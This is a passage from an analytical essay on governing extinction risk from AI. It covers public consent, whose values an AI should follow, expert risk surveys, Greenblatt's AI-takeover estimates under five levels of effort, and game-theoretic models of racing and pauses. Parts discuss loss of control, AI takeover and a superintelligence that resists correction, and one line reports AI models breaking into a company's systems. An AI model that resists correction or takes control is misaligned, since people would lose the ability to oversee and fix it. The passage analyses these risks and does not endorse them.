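The taxi driver asks his passengers, but Häggström observes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his products might endanger. The first nuclear test, in 1945, also went ahead without anyone asking the public. Manhattan Project physicists had considered beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable."

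The case for requiring consent is that people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives, even when the odds are good. A surgeon who knows far more than her patient still may not operate if he refuses. Political philosophers make a similar point about government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports Viehoff's argument that we can accept that experts know best and still deny that this gives them authority over everyone else. *Democratising Risk* urges scholars who study human extinction to make their judgments more democratic, partly because their advice could do harm.

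But the medical rule can't apply literally, because if each of eight billion people had a veto, somebody would always use it. Häggström accepts that this would block every large project that affects many people, so he asks instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", ideally through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

Another possibility is to ask governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that would enforce rules that states agree on. If every state in the agreement had to approve new rules, any one of them could stop the whole industry. Requiring unanimous approval may be reasonable when the project could endanger all humanity, but the major powers would probably not accept an arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

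There is a serious moral case against a public veto as well as a practical one, because stopping can also harm people who haven't agreed to it. A woman with a fatal disease might gladly accept a 5% risk for the chance of a cure. She hasn't agreed to die of her disease, any more than her neighbour has agreed to the risk from AI, and a majority that votes to stop imposes its decision on her. A vote to go ahead would also override people who disagree. If 60% of the world voted for it, more than three billion people would face a danger they had refused. A vote may be the fairest way to decide, but it doesn't let each person accept or refuse the risk for themselves, as a surgeon's patient can.

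No one has held such a vote, and opinion polls are a poor substitute. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates | Respondents | What the question asked | Answers favouring caution |
|---|---|---|---|
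| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (43% slow down, 12% stop) |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% (47% slow down, 30% stop) |
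| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and both asked what companies should do, but their results differ by 22 percentage points. Quinnipiac asked only about powerful systems, and only about waiting until someone could evaluate their safety, which is much easier to support than an open-ended slowdown. More than twice as many people chose "stop" in that poll. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

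Concern about the pace of AI is common in both parties, but more so among Democrats. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the other three polls that reported results by party, 64% to 82% of Democrats and 54% to 59% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

These polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution, but weak evidence that Americans would refuse to let anyone build superintelligence. None of the questions mentioned extinction or how much risk to accept, and many respondents may have been thinking about their jobs. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would face the risk.

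A real public veto could greatly reduce the chance that a company builds something dangerous. It would protect people much less if it applied only in democracies, because other governments could continue development without asking their citizens. A veto could also leave people in more danger if superintelligence would have protected them from other disasters.

### Whose values an AI should follow

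People who agreed to build a powerful AI would still have to decide what it should do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel points out that "aligned" could mean several things. An AI might follow a person's instructions, what she meant by them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if better informed, her interests, or moral values that also protect other people.

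These can conflict even on the question of extinction. A government might ask an AI adviser whether to launch a superintelligence that has a 50% chance of killing everyone. An adviser designed to maximise citizens' life expectancy would say yes, if it made Bostrom's assumptions about how much longer survivors would live. One designed to respect citizens' stated wishes would almost certainly say no.

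Gabriel thinks AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair after reflection, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it in. People reasonably disagree about morality, so even a designer who had found the true theory would be imposing it on everyone else. He considers three ways to find such principles.

One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already share for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist may both oppose torture but disagree about why it is wrong. Human rights are the obvious candidate. But such principles tend to be general, and people who support a right to life still disagree about abortion and assisted dying.

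Another is the veil of ignorance, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. People choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be a shareholder in an AI company or a farmer in Malawi would presumably want the benefits of AI to reach both, and would probably want strong protection against disaster too. This is a good way to expose selfish arguments, but people can only imagine being behind the veil, and they may imagine different things.

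The remaining approach is to combine people's actual opinions, for example by voting. This is more democratic, but majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three equal groups rank what an AI should put first:

- one prefers health to freedom, and freedom to equality
- one prefers freedom to equality, and equality to health
- one prefers equality to health, and health to freedom

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer health to freedom, two-thirds prefer freedom to equality, and two-thirds prefer equality to health. Whichever value the AI puts first, a majority would prefer another. Somebody has to choose a voting rule to settle this, and that choice can decide which value comes first.

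The best argument for letting a small group choose is that somebody has to write the first version. Developers already decide which requests their models refuse, and they can't wait for everyone in the world to agree. A careful group might also produce something more coherent than a worldwide committee would. These are fair reasons for a temporary arrangement, but poor ones for letting a few people decide permanently. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also cites the political theorist Landemore, who argues that groups with varied ways of thinking reach better decisions than even very able individual experts. If she is right, relying on a small group would be unwise even if it meant well.

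The greatest danger is that a powerful AI would make one group's mistakes permanent. If Europeans had built such a system in 1750 and given it the values of their educated classes, it might have defended slavery and kept women from voting. Those mistakes became less common because later generations could argue, rebel and change the law. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, and a superintelligence that resisted correction could prevent anyone from fixing them. Giving it values fairly agreed on by everyone alive would be safer than giving it one company's views, but that agreement could also be wrong.

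That is a strong reason to build systems whose values people can revise. But whoever controls the system next could revise them too, perhaps to remove a rule against helping dictators. Many countries handle a similar problem with a constitution, which makes a few protections hard to change and leaves most matters to ordinary politics. An AI might have a few firm prohibitions, such as never helping to make a plague, while people could still revise its other values. That seems better than making all its values permanent, or none, although people would still argue about which prohibitions to include.

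The choice of values matters little unless somebody solves alignment. If somebody does, the choice affects whether people keep any control over their future more than it affects whether they survive.

### Few hands or many

Spreading powerful AI widely makes misuse more likely because more people could misuse it. If each holder had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of trying to use it to kill millions, the chance of an attempt would be about 0.03% a year with three holders, but 100,000 holders would make about ten attempts a year. A single success would be enough to kill millions.

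Concentrating control of advanced AI, rather than spreading it widely, could make it easier for one group to seize power. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists "particularly repressive and long-lived dictatorships" among the catastrophes that AI could bring about. If only three companies or governments had robot armies that obeyed every order, each would have a better chance of seizing power than if thousands of rivals had such armies too.

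Defenders also benefit when AI is widely available. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. This is a good argument for spreading AI where defences can keep up with attacks, as they may in computer security. The argument is weaker for engineered viruses, because hospitals can't treat patients as quickly as companies can fix software.

The disagreement is partly about which disaster is worse. Misuse could kill enormous numbers of people, whereas a dictatorship might leave nearly everyone alive but without freedom, perhaps forever. Someone who thinks survival matters above all has a reason to want only a few well-guarded groups to have advanced AI, as long as those groups are competent. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be almost as bad as extinction may accept a higher risk of attack. Companies can narrow the conflict by letting the public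 use a model through a service that blocks dangerous requests, which spreads the benefits, although the companies still have the power.

A third option is for nobody to have the most dangerous systems. At the DealBook Summit in New York on November 18, 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so the world now needed "a more blunt intervention."

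Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." If he is right, a ban could create what people fear from concentrated AI, a government powerful enough to watch and control everyone.

Hodak's warning seems exaggerated for the first years of Hendrycks's pause, but it might come true if the pause were indefinite. The largest training runs need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and governments could inspect these centres without reading anyone's messages. But if better methods eventually allowed people to train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned one. Bostrom raises this possibility, and also warns that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

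Some supporters of a ban accept part of this objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a possible treaty and concedes that it would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course does. That comparison is reasonable if a few companies or governments would otherwise come to control superintelligence. It is much less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, because the treaty's inspections would begin long before anyone could control superintelligence.

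### Which disagreements would survive better facts

A choice is a true dilemma if every option sacrifices something of moral importance, even when people know all the relevant facts. The choice between keeping AI in a few hands and spreading it widely is the one most likely to stop being a dilemma once the facts are known. If defences proved cheaper than attacks, people could spread AI widely without much fear of misuse. If inspectors could enforce a ban by visiting a few hundred data centres, they would not need to spy on the public. But if anyone with a laptop could design a plague, and only constant surveillance could stop them, people would have to give up a great deal of either safety or freedom.

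Better facts would settle the question of acceptable risk only in some cases. Few people would object to going ahead if everyone knew that the chance of extinction was one in a billion, and few would want to if it were 90%. If three more months of testing would remove nearly all the danger, both Bostrom and Häggström could support the wait. The question is harder when the risk stays at a few percent and many years of research would lower it only slowly. Superintelligence might save many of the about 62 million people who die every year. But launching it early would put everyone else at risk, along with all the generations that might follow, and we can't determine by measurement how much weight those generations deserve.

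People would also go on disagreeing about values if they knew every relevant fact, since someone who puts freedom first need not be wrong about anything an experiment could reveal. But just as people who lose one vote in a democracy can try to win the next, those who lose a disagreement over an AI's values can try to change them later, as long as people can still correct the AI. The loss becomes tragic only if someone makes the choice irreversible.

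Consent is the clearest true dilemma of the four. Good evidence that a system was safe would persuade many people to accept it, but probably not everyone. A man dying of a disease that superintelligence could cure might want it built, while a mother might refuse to risk her child's life. Even if they agreed about every probability, no decision would respect both their wishes.

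## How experts' estimates change when action is assumed

Arguments about how much to sacrifice for safety matter only if precautions would work. One way to learn whether experts think they would is to ask for conditional estimates, meaning estimates of how likely an outcome is if something else happens, such as governments taking action. In ordinary surveys, each researcher has to guess what governments and companies will do, but a conditional question specifies this. If a researcher estimates the risk twice, once assuming action and once assuming none, the difference shows how much they think action would help.

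The main source of such estimates is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The team asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030.

### Three anonymous rounds

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see the group's answers between rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first estimates, with optional reasons. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's answers along with unsigned comments, and could revise their own answers. Anonymity stops a famous professor's opinion from counting for more than a good argument, and repeating the questions lets people who misread a definition correct their answers. But the method doesn't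 guarantee that experts will reconsider their estimates, and in the later rounds the team filled in each person's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged took no effort.

Most of the experts specialise in AI risks or governance. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

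For each risk, experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI."

### A catastrophe far short of extinction

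In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold for deaths roughly 800 times higher. The study's top level of harm also includes threats to humanity's existence, but experts gave a single probability for the whole level, so nobody can tell how much of that probability refers to extinction.

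The study's different kinds of harm are also not equally bad. It treats $100 billion in damage as equivalent to a million deaths, which values a life at $100,000, less than half of what Charles Jones's model assumes for a single year of life. The team acknowledges that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A 20% chance of catastrophe in this study can therefore include outcomes with heavy financial damage but no mass death.

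### How far the estimates fell

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only people using AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

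For these five risks, the experts thought modest action would reduce the danger by roughly 40 to 60%. These reductions could be off by a few points because most figures in the second set are rounded. The ranking is also uncertain. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12% to 21.6%) overlap.

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, they put only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The drop from 18 to five makes the changes in probability look larger than they were, since a risk that fell from 11% to 9% would have left the list. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

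The team argues that under many risk management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" and require action. This seems reasonable even if the experts overestimated the danger fivefold. Dangerous capabilities would then still have about a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, which is a lot of risk to accept from a commercial product.

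Competitive dynamics had the largest relative reduction in the table, even though companies often cite competition as their reason for not taking precautions. The second scenario assumes that they do take them, so the 58% figure suggests that restraint would help a great deal if it happened, but doesn't measure how likely restraint is. One expert thought AI developers could police one another through a jointly owned insurance company, which would need only a little coordination, but was less confident about rivalry between countries.

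### Why the 24 figures cannot be added up

These risks' probabilities can't be added together because the risks overlap, and adding works only when no two of the events can happen together. Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would total at least 180%, and even with mitigations, 24 risks with at least a 5% chance each would total at least 120%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, regulators fail to check it, and a terrorist uses it to design a virus that kills two million people. This disaster would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, so adding the four categories' probabilities would count it four times.

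Taken at face value, the figures imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe under business as usual is no lower than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. If the 24 risks were completely independent, the chance would be nearly 90% or more. The team warns that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, which should put the chance well below 90%, but the study can't show how far below because the team did not ask how much the risks overlap.

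### What the experts were asked to imagine

The team deliberately kept its description of the mitigations short. It worried that a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would make experts focus on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. Six experts who tested the survey understood the description to mean realistic measures that people could take soon.

Experts on the panel had different policies in mind. One imagined controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Another expected much of the reduction in misalignment risk to come from "slowing down AI progress", which many people would call neither pragmatic nor cheap. The averages mix estimates for these different policies, so a government can't use them to predict what a particular law would achieve. They also don't show the most that action could achieve, because the scenario seems to leave out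 very costly measures, such as a long halt to development.

The same experts answered both scenarios, so differences between two groups of people can't explain the fall. But anyone who estimates the chance of disaster without precautions and then with sensible ones can see which answer should be lower, because giving the same answer twice would mean that cost-effective measures have no effect. Estimated severity fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks, which shows that the experts agreed about the direction of the effect but not that they were right about its size. A better design would randomly assign each expert only one scenario and name the policy.

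Even that would measure only what experts believe action would achieve. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, while this study is more like asking doctors how well they expect an unnamed drug to work. The doctors may know a lot, but because they specialise in the disease, they may overestimate both how dangerous it is and how much their treatments help.

Neither scenario is a forecast. An expert who thought the two equally likely and shared the panel's average estimates would put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%.

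### Who is responsible and who is exposed

The panel also rated, on five-point scales, how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk and how vulnerable they are to it. For nearly all the risks, developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5. AI users and members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but the affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

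This gap weakens developers' incentive to make AI safer. A company that delays a release for three months of extra tests pays for the delay, while the added safety mostly benefits other people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, points out that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine. In those industries, enforced standards and legal liability give manufacturers a reason to protect the public, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

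The moral problem would remain even with better incentives. Suppose a law made AI developers pay $1 million for every person their systems killed. A company considering releasing a system with a 1% chance of killing a million people would have an expected liability of $10 billion. If it expected to earn $20 billion, it would still have a financial reason to release the system, and the people at risk would still have had no say. Unlike air passengers, who choose to fly, people who have never used AI can't opt out of the risk of an engineered pandemic.

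Extinction changes the problem somewhat, because developers would die along with everyone else. One expert on the panel noted that each AI company's recklessness endangers the staff of all the others. The expert also pointed out that a company that caused human extinction would never be held liable for it. The threat of damages can't deter a company from causing extinction if nobody would survive to collect them. The unfairness of this risk is more about who gets to decide than about who is exposed.

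Some experts wanted users to bear more of the responsibility. One, writing about discrimination by AI, argued that if we blamed manufacturers for knife crime, they would make blunt knives. This is a good argument for everyday harms, where the damage is limited and a court can punish the culprit, but it is much weaker for a weapon that could kill millions, because punishing the user afterwards would be too late.

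The ratings don't show who is to blame, because the team defined responsibility as a mixture of a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm. A 5 for governments might mean only that they have the power to help. The team also thinks better evidence could resolve most disagreements about vulnerability, but disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. Disagreements about responsibility would therefore count as ethical even if everyone accepted the same estimates of risk.

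### Few estimates concern extinction itself

No large group of experts seems to have estimated the chance of human extinction both with and without a particular policy. The audience at the 2026 Harvard event estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment if companies proceed "largely unimpeded", but the organisers did not ask them to estimate the risk if companies are impeded.

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop on which policies would most reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered a typical question. One pair of forecasts suggested that policies on AI hardware would change by 17 percentage points the chance that more than ten organisations are at the forefront of AI in 2030. This is hard to translate into an effect on extinction risk, because having fewer developers might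 reduce racing between them but also concentrate power.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked directly about extinction from AI by 2100. Their eight superforecasters gave it an average chance of 0.25%, and their 11 concerned experts 16.8%. Participants then said how various events would change their estimates. Two of these events included a failure to act:

- **A disaster with no effective response.** By 2050, AI kills more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk. The superforecasters' estimates rose by an average factor of 23. The experts did not get this question.
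- **Heavy investment and little political attention.** By 2070, spending on computing power is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety. The experts' estimates rose by an average factor of 4.2, and the superforecasters' by 1.3.

These results come from very few people. Only seven superforecasters answered the first question, and one strong opinion had a large influence on the average. Only five experts answered the second. On a third question, about AI shutting many people out of voting, banking or housing, eight superforecasters' estimates rose by an average factor of 13, mostly because one person's estimate rose a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven's estimates barely changed on average.

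The two events also combine inaction with other bad news. Someone might become more worried because AI had killed a million people, whatever governments did next. To isolate the effect of inaction, McCaslin and colleagues would have had to describe the same disaster followed by an effective response.

A more general problem with conditional estimates is that an event can be a sign of danger or safety without causing it. The superforecasters became slightly less worried when told to assume that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070, perhaps because this suggested there would be no AGI at all. Someone who heard that every major government had passed emergency laws on AI might become more worried, even if the laws helped, because something must have frightened the governments.

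The estimates that most directly compare different levels of human effort come from one person. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort and gives the chance of an AI takeover under each. People might survive a takeover, so it is closer to permanent disempowerment than to extinction. A table in a critique by Charbel Raphael combines these figures with the probability of each plan.

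| Plan | What people do | Probability of the plan | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited resources | 45% | 45% |
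| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | 15% | 75% |

Only one of the five plans can happen, so multiplying each plan's probability by its risk and adding the results gives the overall chance of takeover, about 38%. Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of that total. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84%. This is a much larger reduction than the 272 experts expected from pragmatic mitigations, but Plan A also requires far more. Greenblatt has since come to expect a smaller reduction.

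On these figures, what people do greatly affects the risk, but the 7% that remains under the best plan is still higher than the typical AI researcher's estimate of the whole risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail a future like Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, which is consistent with the 5% chance listed for Plan A in the table.

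## Models of racing and restraint

Even a plan that nearly everyone expected to reduce the risk might never be carried out, because each developer could gain by racing, no matter what the others did. Economists and game theorists have modeled this problem. The danger from AI is an input to their models, so the models can't be used to estimate it. But they can help identify which kinds of restraint would lower the risk, and when rivals would have a reason to accept them.

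### Why rivals race when both would rather not

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives an example in which two countries must each decide whether to race to advanced AI or pause. Each values survival at 1 and control over the technology at a further 4. They share control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that races alone gets full control. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything either country values is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

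If both pause, each can expect 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other results follow in the same way:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A races** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both countries know that racing makes a catastrophe four times as likely.

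Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, and the dilemma depends on them. If one country racing alone created a 40% chance of catastrophe, racing alone would be worth 60% × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause, so each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If any racing created an 80% chance of catastrophe, each would do better to pause even while the other raced. Countries therefore have the strongest reason to race when they believe the danger is serious but moderate. Convincing them that it is extreme could remove the dilemma, but only if both were convinced.

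*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. For example, if nine laboratories decide that a system is too dangerous to build, a tenth that disagrees may build it.

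### How many teams, and what they know

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

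The result depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and on "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where enmity is 1 and the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
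|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this model, extra teams raise the risk because each one is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose gives up little by cutting corners on safety. Knowing each team's strength also raises the risk, because a weak team has to take risks to win and a strong team with a rival close behind has to take them to stay ahead. With five teams that lack this knowledge, halving the enmity between them would reduce the risk from 60% to 20%.

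Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and differences in skill that count five times as much as precautions, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

The teams in this model can't make agreements, so all they can do with information about a rival is race against it. Teams that could agree to slow down would need information to check that the others were complying, so the model doesn't show that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

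### Turning danger over time into a probability

Newer models treat catastrophe as something that could happen in any month. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a disaster during that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the danger in later months matters only if people survived the earlier ones.

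A 75% probability means that e^(−H) = 0.25, so *H* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Precautions that halve or quarter the hazard have these effects:

- Halving *H* to 0.693 lowers the probability to 50%.
- Quartering *H* to 0.347 lowers it to about 29%.

Halving the hazard behind a 75% risk therefore removes only a third of the probability, leaving 50%. When the risk is small, the probability falls almost in proportion to the hazard, so halving the hazard behind a 5% risk leaves about 2.5%. Reducing the risk from 75% to 5% requires cutting the hazard by a factor of 27.

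### Where the 75% comes from

Gan used this formula in three papers on pacing AI, published in October and November 2026. All three model the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it surpasses top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when systems are most capable and improving fastest.

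Companies divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. What they learn about safety protects every later system. A month of safety research at full speed reduces all later hazard by 8.3%, and a year reduces it by about 64%.

Gan's 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. The document gives the figure "for the sake of example" and describes the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain. Axios' *First look* reports that the project also advocates delaying superintelligence until 2040, so a sceptic has little reason to accept the figure on the project's authority.

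The benefit of extra time is also partly an assumption. The project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments could lower the risk from 75% to around 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research in the model to match that guess. The three papers therefore show how the risk would respond to people's choices if the danger is large and safety research works fairly well, but they are not evidence for either assumption.

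### Three companies with and without a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. The first to succeed has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
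|---|---|
| All three race and finish in 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops, and the other two choose their own speed | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that may delay them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no deadline and finish in 69 months | 5.8% |

Each company races because speed improves its chance of winning the prize and because it ignores the danger its speed poses to the other two. A racing company would accept another month of delay only if that lowered *H* by at least 0.083. If the companies decided together, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025, because a shared delay doesn't change who wins.

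One company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its rivals cut the share of their computing power spent on more capable AI from 50% to 35%, but they still race. Without a speed limit, raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would lower the risk only to 54%, partly because safer companies would choose to race faster. By the same reasoning, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary accord on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026.

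In the model, the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8% depends on companies being able to take more than four years longer. If they could delay by at most a year, the chance would still be 47%, nearly two-thirds of what it is when all three race. A year is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up with a halted American industry.

Gan repeats the calculation with a lower starting hazard, so that racing brings a 25% chance of catastrophe. The common rule then lowers it to 3.8%, close to the result of the first calculation, because companies that act together wait longer when the danger is greater. But the method doesn't work if the starting probability is below about 12%, so we can't use the main comparison to estimate what a common rule would achieve if the risk is 5%, as the typical AI researcher estimates.

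The common rule is also only the one that would be best for the companies. It leaves out the lives of everyone else, which are a reason to go even slower, and the benefits of better AI to customers and patients, which are a reason to go faster. Charles Jones's growth model includes those benefits.

### Two countries and a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, six months behind the leader. The follower gets most of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries, so if the leader stopped, the follower would slow down and take about 12 months to catch up. The results depend heavily on when the danger ends.

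| What the countries do | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and keep to it | 6.7% | 79% |

A joint pause of only 12 months would leave a 27% risk, barely lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. In this model, an agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, because the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than a year.

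The lower figures in the first column depend on the strong assumption that whichever country finishes first can also end the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower carries on with less safety knowledge than the leader, the risk is 79% even if both countries pause for two years. In that case, an agreement would need to cover how both countries finish the work, as well as when they stop.

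Some forms of restraint can backfire. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most useful late, when systems are most dangerous and can help most with safety research. Gan finds that if only the leader does this, by obeying a cap on monthly risk, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. The follower catches up just as both countries reach the most dangerous systems. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly lowers the risk to 41%.

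In the payoff table, each country could gain by secretly racing while the other kept to a pause. Monitoring can deter this even if it isn't very reliable. Suppose a country that cheats has a 32% chance of being caught in time, in which case the other country starts racing too. The expected payoff from cheating is then 32% × 1.0 + 68% × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than the payoff from keeping the agreement.

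But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster the later it began. The time needed falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would have to work faster, at greater cost, until the agreement was no longer worth paying for. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, short of the 24-month pause that gives the 6.7% figure. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for at least 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement from the start.

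These dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up. When Gan replaces the 40% risk from a race in the payoff table with the 80% from the larger model, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than race. Its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made racing less dangerous. With that change, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Other considerations might keep countries in the agreement, such as their reputations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason to comply if countries can't shut down each other's AI.

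### What slowing down cannot reduce

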